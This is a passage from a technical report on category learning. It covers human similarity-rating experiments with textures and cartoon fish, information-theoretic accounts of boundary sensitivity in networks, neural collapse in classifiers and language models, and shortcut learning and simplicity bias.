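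They also expected the distances within and between categories to be equal at k = 1 before the network saw any labels. They found a small difference, because even one covariant feature puts some distance between the categories (22 compared with 18 in the table). The difference disappeared when they made that feature less prominent by bringing its two values closer together. This change did not alter the general pattern as k fell.

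### People who sort textures and fish

The model predicts that learning a category with fewer covariant features will change people's perception of similarity more, except at the lowest values of k. In each of the main tests, people rated the similarity of pairs of items, learned to sort the items by trial and error with feedback, and then rated the same pairs again. Those who reached and kept an accuracy of 80% counted as learners.

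Pérez-Gay and colleagues used square textures made of many tiny black-and-white patterns scattered at random. These textures made it hard to learn the category by putting a rule into words. A later study by Pérez-Gay and colleagues used the cartoon fish described earlier, whose features are easy to see and name.

| Experiment | People | Covariant features | Separation in learners | Compression in learners |
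|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, laboratory | 41 | 4 or 5 of 6 | Yes | Not significant overall |
| Textures, online | 57 | 2 to 5 of 5 | Yes, but not reliably more than in non-learners | Yes |
| Fish, laboratory | About 90 | 1 to 4 of 6 | Yes | Yes |

Separation and compression did not always occur together. In the first texture experiment, learners rated members of different categories as more different after 400 training trials, but compression was significant only for those given the easier version, with five covariant features. In the online experiment, learners showed both effects. But non-learners also rated items from different categories as more different than before, and only compression clearly distinguished the two groups. There were just 12 non-learners, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference in separation.

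The fish gave the clearest result. After 200 training trials, learners' ratings of difference, on a scale from 1 to 9, rose by an average of 1.52 for fish of different kinds and fell by 1.17 for fish of the same kind. Non-learners saw just as many fish and received just as much feedback, but their ratings rose by only about 0.45 for fish of different kinds and hardly changed for fish of the same kind. Exposure alone therefore can't explain most of the change in the learners.

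None of the experiments confirmed the predicted effect of k. In the online texture experiment, separation shrank as the number of covariant features fell, whereas in the networks it grew. Pérez-Gay and colleagues suggest that people who had harder categories learned them later and so had less practice at sorting correctly. In support of this, people who needed more trials to learn showed less separation, with a correlation of −0.51. Harder categories did not put the networks at this disadvantage, because each network trained until it reached the same high accuracy. The explanation also fits the toy calculation, in which separation depends on weights that keep growing after the learner can sort the items.

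For the fish, k had no detectable effect on separation or compression. All the learners reported using a single feature, however many were available, and the most common was the side fin near the middle of the body. Pérez-Gay and colleagues argue that this is why k made no difference. That is plausible, but with 35 learners spread over four values of k, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

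### Do the items look different, or do people attend to them differently?

Some psychologists hold that knowledge of categories can change only what people attend to before they perceive something or how they judge it afterwards, not perception itself. Someone who has learned that the side fin matters might look at the side fin and base the rating on that. Or they might rate two fish as more different because the fish have different names.

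Pérez-Gay and colleagues give several replies to the second possibility. One is that people sorted the fish by pressing keys rather than naming them. This is not very convincing, because the keys were K and L, the first letters of "Kailfish" and "Limfish". A better reply is that others in their laboratory found the same effect when they tested whether people could tell items apart instead of asking for ratings.

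They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A signal over the back of the head, 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, became stronger in learners but not in non-learners. Signals this early usually reflect visual processing, but this one also becomes stronger when people attend to a particular location. People whose signal grew more tended to show larger changes in their ratings (a correlation of 0.28). A later signal, which researchers associate with decisions and recollection, correlated more strongly with these changes (0.45).

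For the fish, the attention explanation remains a serious possibility, and Pérez-Gay and colleagues accept that it may account for part of the effect. It is harder to apply to the textures, whose features had no fixed location to look at. In earlier work with textures, the early signal was associated with the change in perceived similarity, and the late signal with sorting accuracy. But as Pérez-Gay and colleagues also point out, a training session of under an hour is unlikely to produce lasting changes in perception.

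The dispute doesn't much affect the comparison with networks. If attending to the side fin means giving the other features little weight, an attention account and a network with small weights on irrelevant features predict the same changes in similarity. The two accounts of human perception differ on the stage at which the weighting happens, which can't be determined from ratings.

### Why the usual loss favours sensitivity near a boundary

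So far we have mostly looked at irrelevant features. In the colour example, wavelength is relevant because it determines the category, but some steps in wavelength look larger than others. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) derive this kind of stretching from the same logarithmic loss used to train the logistic unit.

Let Y be the category, S the item and R its representation in the last hidden layer. Averaged over all possible items, the loss has three parts:

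average loss = H(Y|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)] + D

H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the category that remains when one knows the item exactly. It is above zero when some items are ambiguous, and training can't change it. I(Y;S) is the mutual information between category and item, or how much knowing the item reduces uncertainty about the category. I(Y;R) is the same quantity for the representation, so the bracket is the information about the category the network loses before the output layer. D measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the best ones that R allows.

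For example, two equally common categories have an uncertainty of ln 2 = 0.69. If the representation always leaves a 90% chance of one category and 10% of the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33, so I(Y;R) is 0.37. With an ideal output layer, D is zero, and the hidden layers can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y;R).

In a network without noise, any layer that gives every item a different representation keeps all the information, however close together or far apart those representations are. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore assume that the activations are slightly noisy. They note that dropout, a common training method that randomly disturbs activations, has a similar effect. With noise, two items whose representations are close together become hard to distinguish, which matters most if they belong to different categories.

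Suppose the position x along one underlying feature determines the probability of each category. For a wide layer with weak noise, they derive the approximation

I(Y;R) = I(Y;X) − ½ × average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

F_cat is the categorical Fisher information, which measures how quickly the category probabilities change with x. F_code is the neural Fisher information, which measures how quickly the representation changes with x relative to the noise. If the units have independent noise of equal variance, F_code is the sum of the squared slopes of their activations, divided by that variance. A large F_code therefore means the layer puts neighbouring values of x far apart.

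The network loses little information if F_code is large wherever F_cat is large. Making F_code large everywhere would be better still, but units have a limited range of activations, so they can't respond steeply at every x.

### Two overlapping categories

For two categories, F_cat is the product of their probabilities times the squared slope of the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. Take two equally common categories with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, centred at −1 and +1 with a variance of 1. The log odds for the right-hand category are then 2x, with a slope of 2 everywhere, so

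F_cat(x) = 4 × P(right) × P(left)

| x | P(right) | F_cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

A small change in x alters the category probabilities a lot at the boundary, x = 0, but very little at x = 2. Suppose half the items are at x = 0 and half at x = 2, and the values of F_code at these two points must add up to 2. If both values are 1, the average of F_cat/F_code is 0.54. The average reaches its minimum of 0.40 when F_code is 1.58 at the boundary and 0.42 at x = 2, so the best code has most of its sensitivity near the boundary.

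In this example, the best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that when the constraint is instead on how much information the representation carries about the item, the best F_code equals F_cat. The exact relation depends on the constraint, but F_code should be larger where F_cat is larger.

This also gives a prediction for perception experiments. If neural coding is efficient, the ability to discriminate two nearby items equals the size of the step between them times the square root of F_code. If F_code equals F_cat, a step at the boundary is 3.8 times as easy to detect as a step of the same size at x = 2.

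### The maximum can lie beside the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that when two categories have different spreads, F_cat generally does not peak exactly at the boundary, the point where both categories are equally likely. In one of their examples, the left-hand category has a standard deviation of 1 and the right-hand category a standard deviation of 2, with the centres still at −1 and +1. Their formulas give a boundary at x = 0.24, where F_cat is 0.51, and a maximum F_cat of 0.70 at x = 0.81, where an item has a 72% chance of being in the right-hand category.

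The product of the two probabilities peaks at the boundary, but the log odds now change faster as x increases, because the narrower category thins out more and more steeply. The peak of F_cat therefore moves towards the wider category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the shift is usually small, unless one category is much wider than the other. So learning stretches the representation roughly at the boundary, but the point of greatest stretching measured in an experiment may not be the boundary itself.

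### A test with handwritten digits

Nobody knows the true category probabilities for images, so F_cat can't be calculated directly. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal instead examined a series of 31 images that change gradually from a 4 into a 9, two digits that are easy to confuse. They used networks they had trained to recognize all ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, with noise in the second.

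After training, F_code along this series, averaged over ten training runs, was largest around the point where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The results were similar for a series from 1 to 7 and for a network with four hidden layers. F_code was also almost proportional to a simpler measure, the cosine distance between the representations of neighbouring images. This is useful because F_code is difficult to compute in most deep networks. *Categorical Perception*, an earlier study by the same researchers, had used the simpler measure and found similar stretching in convolutional networks, including ones that distinguished cats from dogs.

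These tests support the general prediction, but not the exact formula. They compare the peak in F_code with the network's own category probabilities, which may differ from the true ones. The theory also assumes that the network has adapted to the full distribution of items, whereas real networks learn from a finite sample. The predicted pattern still appears in these networks, which suggests that this assumption isn't essential.

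### Directions that do not lead to another category

When items vary along several features, F_cat becomes a matrix. With two categories, it is nonzero in only one direction at each point, the direction in which the category probabilities change fastest. At the boundary, this direction is perpendicular to the boundary. For two Gaussian categories with the same spread and the same correlations between features, this direction is the same everywhere and is the one LDA would choose. With M categories, there are at most M − 1 such directions at each point.

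F_cat is zero in all other directions, so sensitivity to them doesn't reduce the loss, but the formula doesn't penalize it either. A network with spare sensitivity could keep two members of a category far apart along an irrelevant feature and still have the lowest possible loss. Compression of irrelevant differences therefore needs another cause, such as a limit on the network's total sensitivity.

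Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's simulations show a relative loss of sensitivity to differences that don't help tell categories apart. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units on three overlapping Gaussian categories in a plane. Near the boundary between two categories, the last hidden layer became most sensitive to movement across the boundary. Sensitivity to movement along the boundary kept shrinking relative to this as training went on, except where all three categories overlapped and both directions carried information about the category.

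## What happens to the differences among members of one category?

In the small networks of the previous section, training with labels brought members of a category closer together but usually left some distance between them. In large image classifiers, that distance can shrink almost to nothing. A classifier's loss is still above zero when it first sorts every training photograph correctly, and engineers commonly keep training after that. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last hidden layer during this extra training and found that its activations move towards a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse.

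### The four parts of neural collapse

Let h be an item's representation in the last hidden layer and μ_c the average representation of class c. Subtracting the average of all the class means from μ_c gives the centred class mean m_c. The output layer computes a total w_c·h + b_c for each class and picks the class with the largest total. With C classes of equal size, four things happen as training continues:

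1. The members of each class converge on their mean, so h − μ_c goes to zero.
2. The centred means become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The output weights line up with the means, so w_c becomes proportional to m_c.
4. The network picks the class with the nearest mean, so the largest w_c·h + b_c belongs to the class with the smallest distance |h − μ_c|.

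Papyan and colleagues prove that parts 3 and 4 follow from parts 1 and 2 if the output layer is the best one for the given representations.

The cosine in part 2 follows from the centring. The centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. If all C of them have length r and every pair has the same cosine, then

C r² + C(C − 1) r² × cosine = 0

which gives a cosine of −1/(C − 1). For means of length 1:

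| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance between two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 2.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 120° | 1.73 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 109.5° | 1.63 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° | 1.41 |

Three category means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape for C categories, a simplex equiangular tight frame, needs C − 1 dimensions.

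### How Papyan and colleagues measured it

"Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" reports experiments on 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data on seven image datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and family, the paper tracks the last layer of the network with the lowest error on new images. During training, the lengths of the class means became more alike. The cosines between them also became more alike and approached −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.

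Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if the centred means of C categories are equally long, the average cosine between pairs of them is always exactly −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. The spread of the cosines is therefore the important measurement. Suppose the means are (2, 1, 0) for cats, (2, −1, 0) for dogs, (−2, 0, 1) for cars and (−2, 0, −1) for trucks. The cosine is 0.6 between the two animals and between the two vehicles, and −0.8 between any animal and any vehicle. The average over the six pairs is −0.33, the same as for a regular tetrahedron, where all four means are equally far apart, although here cats are much closer to dogs than to trucks.

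For the variation within classes, Papyan and colleagues used

trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of the items around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. Roughly, this divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, in the directions along which the class means differ. It ignores all other directions. For the two-unit layer from the beginning of this report, the measure is exactly zero, even though an irrelevant feature keeps A1 and A2 apart. A low value therefore shows that the variation within classes hardly blurs the line between them, but it doesn't prove that the members of a class coincide.

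*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares the spread of each class with the length of its mean. On MNIST, the spread was only about 0.00075 times that length, so each class had collapsed almost to a single point. On ImageNet, substantial variation within classes remained.

### Why the training loss favours this arrangement

The usual explanation, which Kothapalli (2022) reviews in *Neural Collapse*, treats the last-layer representations as if training could set them directly, with the earlier layers able to map any item to any point. Suppose two members of a class have totals of 1 and 3 in favour of the correct answer. Their logistic losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If both had a total of 2, the average loss would be 0.127. The loss curve bends upwards, so moving the members of a class to their average never increases their average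 loss.

That argument covers only differences that affect the output. The theory removes the others with a small penalty on the squared lengths of the representations, similar to weight decay. The average squared length of a class's representations is the squared length of their mean plus their variance, so any variation within the class adds to the penalty.

Because of the same curve, when lengths are limited, the loss is lowest if all classes are equally far apart. With three classes, for example, the loss is 0.143 if the correct class leads one rival by 2 and the other by 4, but 0.095 if it leads both by 3.

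*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases, every optimum of this simplified problem is collapsed. But real networks can't place items freely, and they train differently from the simplified model. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) therefore analyses a three-layer network with a squared-error loss and proves that an idealized form of gradient descent leads to part 1, the collapse within classes.

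If collapse were complete, the last layer of a network with ten classes would represent every item as one of only ten points. It would preserve the fact that a photograph shows a cat, but not which cat. It would also lose the fact that cats look more like dogs than like trucks, because the means of all three classes would be 1.49 apart. This argument doesn't depend on the items themselves, so a network flexible enough to fit random labels should form the same arrangement for those labels.

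### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network's representations still contain differences among members of one category. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little in common: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, its representations collapsed into five evenly spaced groups, as the theory predicts.

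Yet photographs of dogs remained slightly closer to each other than to photographs of airplanes. To find out how much of the original division survived, Yang and colleagues

- flattened the representations of each merged class onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together,
- split the result into two clusters, without using the original labels,
- used the ten clusters as labels for training a linear probe on the full representations, and
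- tested the probe on new photographs, matching clusters to original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

The probe was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the clusters had split each pair arbitrarily, the accuracy would have been close to 50%. The method does require knowing that each merged class has two parts.

This is compatible with the measured collapse because the collapse measure depends on the size of the differences within a class, while a probe can magnify small ones. Suppose that, in a merged class, the dogs are at +0.01 and the airplanes at −0.01 along some direction, each with a spread of 0.001. If the merged classes are about 1 apart, this difference adds roughly 0.0001 to the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. But a probe with a weight of 1,000 on that direction outputs about +10 for the dogs and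 −10 for the airplanes, which separates them almost perfectly.

The finer groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, so they weren't just a result of stopping training early. They depended on the architecture and training settings. Yang and colleagues found them in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

Differences within a category also survived more visibly when the merged classes looked less alike. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official superclasses of five similar classes each. A ResNet-18 trained on these 20 labels mixed crabs with lobsters. It also mixed bicycles with motorcycles, but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues merged classes at random instead, the original classes separated much more clearly.

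### Similarity between classes fades over time

In the five-label experiment, the original classes began to separate early in training, and the merged groups tightened later. Yang and colleagues saw the same order when they split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The representations first formed ten clusters. By the end, training on the labels had separated the random halves of each class, although the ten-class pattern was still faintly visible.

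*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports a more complete version of this change in networks trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, an input might be "768, dark red, small circle" and its label "red circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight labels. Nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle and a red square have something in common, but early in training the networks still placed classes that shared a colour or a shape closer together. Given enough capacity and time, the networks moved towards equal distances between all eight classes.

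So whether cats are closer to dogs than to trucks in a network's last layer can depend on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues also found that the arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, while similarities in meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) similarly reports that other researchers have found a weaker form of collapse in intermediate layers.

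### New photographs, short training and unequal classes

Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to items outside the training set. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only on training items and another that found it on new items and even new classes. On a difficult task, variation within classes may well shrink for new items, but it can't vanish. If all the new photographs of a class were at the same point, the network would give them all the same answer and get each class either entirely right or entirely wrong. The ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues ended training with accuracies between 50% and 64% on new photographs. With complete collapse, they would have had to get at least 350 of the 1,000 classes entirely wrong and most or all of the others entirely right.

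It is also unclear how much collapse helps networks classify new items. In the same experiments, accuracy on new photographs rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after the networks had fitted their training sets, but on ImageNet it fell by 1.0 point for ResNet and 2.7 points for DenseNet.

Many networks never reach this phase. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on any of four datasets within the usual number of training steps. The networks were a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds and faces, and BERT, a language model, trained to classify texts.

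When some classes have many more examples than others, the classes are no longer evenly spaced. With enough imbalance, the simplified theory predicts "minority collapse", in which the output layer stops distinguishing the rare classes from one another. Unlike collapse within a class, this removes distinctions that the labels make.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes an image model trained to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. The model represents about 952,000 classes in only 768 dimensions, so the classes cannot all be equally spaced. The names also group related species, which gives the targets a hierarchy that ordinary class labels lack. After extensive training, the representations of members of the same species still differed, in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

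### Language models

A language model can be treated as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The members of a class are all the contexts that the token follows. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four ways in which language models violate the conditions for collapse: the classes far outnumber the dimensions of the model's representations, some tokens are much more common than others, similar contexts can have different next tokens, and training stops long before the loss is near zero.

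The third condition has the most effect on what information the last layer must keep. In the tiny language from an earlier section, "moves" can follow both "dog" and "glass". Full collapse would give these two contexts the same representation, so the network would have to make the same predictions for both. But the alternative to "moves" is "sleeps" after "dog" and "breaks" after "glass", so making the same predictions would raise the loss. Complete collapse therefore can't be the best arrangement for this kind of task.

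Wu and Papyan trained small language models on simple children's stories. Each of the 29,233 possible next tokens was a class, and the models' representations had at most 1,024 dimensions. Larger models and longer training reduced the variation within classes and spread the class means more evenly, but did not align the output weights with those means.

Part of the apparent collapse of variation within classes in larger models could come from a change of scale. The standard measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to classes that are easily confused. If every representation becomes ten times as long, the standard measure stays the same, but theirs falls by a factor of 100. They also report that the class means grew longer in larger models. Abrahao withdrew an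 earlier claim because a measure of this kind had produced a false trend with model size.

Abrahao instead divided the total variance into three shares that don't depend on scale. One comes from different contexts with the same next word, one from different words in the same group, and one from differences between groups. He formed ten groups by clustering the average representations of the words. Four of his 14 models give an idea of the results:

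| Model | Contexts of the same word | Words in the same group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the models, the first share was between 79% and 91%. It was 69% in the other, GPT-2 XL, whose class means nearly lie along one line. Larger models were not consistently more collapsed. Abrahao argues that the variation within classes is stored information about context. He proves that, in a group of two words, some variation must remain if the choice between them depends on context. In the models he tested, the word averages in a group were more spread out when context gave more information about which word in the group would come next (a correlation of 0.755 after adjusting for other factors).

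These shares also changed during training, but not in the same way as in the artificial languages. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between groups peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training, and then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and the groups come from clustering rather than from people's categories. Still, together with the example of "dog" and "glass", they cast doubt on the idea that more training would complete the collapse and remove the remaining variation.

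### Erased or only made small

A layer can erase a difference completely. If a ReLU unit's total input is −1 for one item and −3 for another, it outputs 0 for both, and if no other unit in the layer distinguishes them, later layers can't either. Whether a small difference is lost depends on the noise. In the example with dogs at +0.01 and airplanes at −0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would leave the two groups perfectly distinguishable in practice. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the best guess would be right only about 54% of the time.

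Ordinary networks compute with very little noise after training, so a small difference can remain in them without having much effect on the output. The ResNet trained on five labels gave dogs and airplanes the same label, and in that sense it had abstracted from the difference between them. But its last layer still contained the difference, and a new output layer with larger weights could use it.

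The VGG networks may have erased such differences, or they may have kept them in a form that didn't produce visible clusters. The same doubt applies to the bicycles and motorcycles. Clustering finds only clearly separated groups, but a probe trained with the original labels might separate classes that look mixed in a plot.

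## When several features go with a category, which one does the network use?

In the fish experiment, every learner reported using a single feature, even when four body parts went with the kind of fish. The data used to train networks also often contains several features that go with a category. Photographs of waterbirds tend to show water as well as the bird, so a network could learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds mostly by the background. It would then misclassify a duck standing in a forest. Researchers call a feature like the water a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

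### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which feature a network uses. A feature's predictivity is the share of items in which it indicates the correct label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it.

Predictivity is easy to calculate, but there is no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several candidates, including how well a linear probe can read the feature from an untrained network and the size of the smallest network that can learn it. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, since they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the feature.

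### Two perfect predictors

Suppose a logistic unit has two input features. The first is +3 for members of A and −3 for members of B, and the second is +1 for A and −1 for B. Both have a predictivity of 100%, but the first has three times the amplitude. If the weights start at zero, the average push on each is half the average product of label and feature, or 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. After one step of size 1, a member of A gets these contributions to its total:

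- first feature: 1.5 × 3 = 4.5
- second feature: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

A feature's amplitude scales both the weight the unit learns and the input which that weight multiplies, so the first feature contributes nine times as much as the second. If a new item has the values +3 and −1, the total is 4 and the unit assigns it to A. More training doesn't change the ratio, because every item adjusts the two weights in the proportion 3 to 1.

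The first step also removes most of the error. The total for a member of A is now 5, which gives p = 0.993 and an error of 0.007. The push on the second weight therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.007. If the second feature were the only one, the error after one step would still be 0.38. After a hundred steps, the second weight is about 0.7, but it would be 4.6 if the unit had learned from that feature alone. This effect is called gradient starvation.

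Learning can slow down more for features that a network has to construct. In the matching problem, a detector grows slowly at first because its output weight is small. If an easy feature cuts the error to a hundredth while the detector is still small, the detector then grows a hundred times more slowly.

### Imperfect predictors

The nine-to-one advantage lasts only because the features never disagree in training. Suppose each feature agrees with the label in 90% of items, independently of the other. After the first step, the first feature still contributes nine times as much as the second (3.6 compared with 0.4). But the two features conflict in 18% of the training items, and half of those items belong to each category. The unit follows the first feature on all of them and is confidently wrong on half. Training therefore reduces the first weight and raises the second until both features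 contribute equally, with weights of 0.73 and 2.2.

Simulations by Hermann and colleagues agree with this calculation. They mixed two noisy features into inputs of 100 numbers and compared each trained network with the best possible classifier, since even that classifier may use the less predictive of two correlated features to some extent. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units biased them towards the more available feature, and further layers strengthened the bias. Networks could favour a feature with a predictivity of 85% over one with 90% if the less predictive feature had a large enough amplitude.

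For very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, they derive a simple rule. The output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

amplitude × distance of the category averages from the boundary

where the distance is in standard deviations. It is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%, so the less predictive feature wins if its amplitude is more than 1.24 times as large. This exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the derivation assumes the lazy regime and uses a quadratic approximation. It is better evidence about the direction of the bias than about its size.

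In images, a feature's area can act as its amplitude. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. The same kind of network, trained on bird photographs, relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds in front of the wrong background.

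A shortcut can also dominate because most training items follow it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with a squared-error loss on items that form clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the direction of a cluster that contains a share π of the items gets a weight of size

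π / (v + π)

where v is the average variance within the clusters. With v = 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the items gets a weight of 0.90 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.33. With v = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. So if items vary a lot, rare exceptions to a shortcut have less influence on the network even after training has converged. This doesn't contradict the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because here the best linear solution itself favours the majority.

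### Digits and vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported a more extreme result in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on these images and tested which half the networks used.

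Replacing the digit with a random one reduced the networks to guessing, while replacing the vehicle had no effect on their answers and almost none on their confidence. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the four networks classified them with 95.4% accuracy without the digits. But that accuracy also means the digit was slightly more predictive in practice, so the image pairs alone don't show that the networks prefer simple features.

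For a cleaner comparison, Shah and colleagues used artificial features and measured each one's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. A single cut separated the classes along the simple feature. Along each complex feature, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands, so the network had to make four or six cuts. Every feature was 100% predictive. The networks could learn the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent, but they relied only on the simple one when it was present, even with 249 complex features available.

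The networks' preference for the simple feature persisted even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the items, which limits its accuracy to 95%, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still ignored the complex features. They were about 95% accurate on new items but between 98% and 99.9% accurate on the training items, so they must have learned many of the training items with an uninformative simple feature individually, even though the complex features could have classified them all.

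### What happens to the unused features

An unused feature can still be present in the representation. To find out how training changes what the representation contains, Hermann and Lampinen (2020, *What shapes feature representations?*) made pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify the pictures by one of these features and used linear probes to measure how well each feature could be read from the upper layers before and after training.

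Colour, shape and texture were all readable well above chance even in untrained networks, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training made the feature that went with the label easier to read, unless its score was already perfect. Scores for the other two features fell below those of the untrained network but stayed above chance, so training suppressed them only partly.

When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured one instead of enhancing both. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less favoured feature became harder to read than before training.

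Correlation with the label did little to prevent a feature from being suppressed. In another experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second agreed with it to varying degrees. Training generally either suppressed the second feature or left it about as readable as before, and the amount of suppression hardly depended on how often the two features matched. Training slightly enhanced the second feature only when they matched in 90% of pictures.

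Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature even if it was less predictive than a harder one. Each input had 32 binary values. Half of them carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard, XOR-type feature with a predictivity of 90%. When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, a network with several hidden layers relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature's predictivity was 80%, still lower than the hard feature's, the network relied more on the easy one. The training set had only 256 items, which may have contributed to this result.

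### Easy features take up more of the representation

Even when a network computes an easy and a hard feature equally well, the easy one can account for much more of the variance in its hidden layers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the first two principal components separated the items by the easy feature alone.

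One reason is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that feature explained kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard feature first, the gap shrank but didn't close.

Another reason is that there are more ways to represent a hard feature. In the hidden layer built earlier for the matching problem, each of the two units has an activation of 2 for one kind of match and 0 otherwise. If the four cases are equally common, the total variance of the two units is 1.5. The average activations are (1, 1) for matches and (0, 0) for non-matches, so whether the features match explains only 0.5 of the variance, or a third. The rest reflects which kind of match it is, a distinction the layer needs to compute the answer. By contrast, an easy feature can have a unit to itself and explain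 all of that unit's variance.

Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by counting the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs. The gap closed only when they counted variance this way and the networks had also learned the hard feature first. They found similar biases in image networks and transformers, though some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed them.

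The bias affects the distances discussed in the previous two sections. If two items differ only in a hard feature, their representations may be close together even though the network always gives them different answers. Hermann and Lampinen had noticed a related problem when comparing networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of a network trained on the easy one alone.

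### Texture and shape

The best-known dispute about which features networks use is whether they rely more on texture or shape. As Hermann and colleagues recount, 2018 studies by Baker and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people use shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled.

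Hermann and Lampinen cite later work in which the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network contained more readable information about shape than about texture, so the network had shape information that it did not fully use. They also cite evidence that altering the training images reduces the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 study whose test images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, with the texture extending into the background. Networks relied more on shape as the researchers faded the background.

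Networks preferred shape to texture in Hermann and Lampinen's own pictures, so convolutional networks don't have a fixed preference for texture. How much of an image the texture covers seems to matter. We also can't infer from the 2018 findings how much today's image models rely on texture, since many of them have a different architecture and learn from far more varied data than the networks of that time.

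### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will give up a simple feature for a more predictive one. They start from the minimum description length principle, which favours the rule that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the rule itself. For N training items, the length is

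L + N × c

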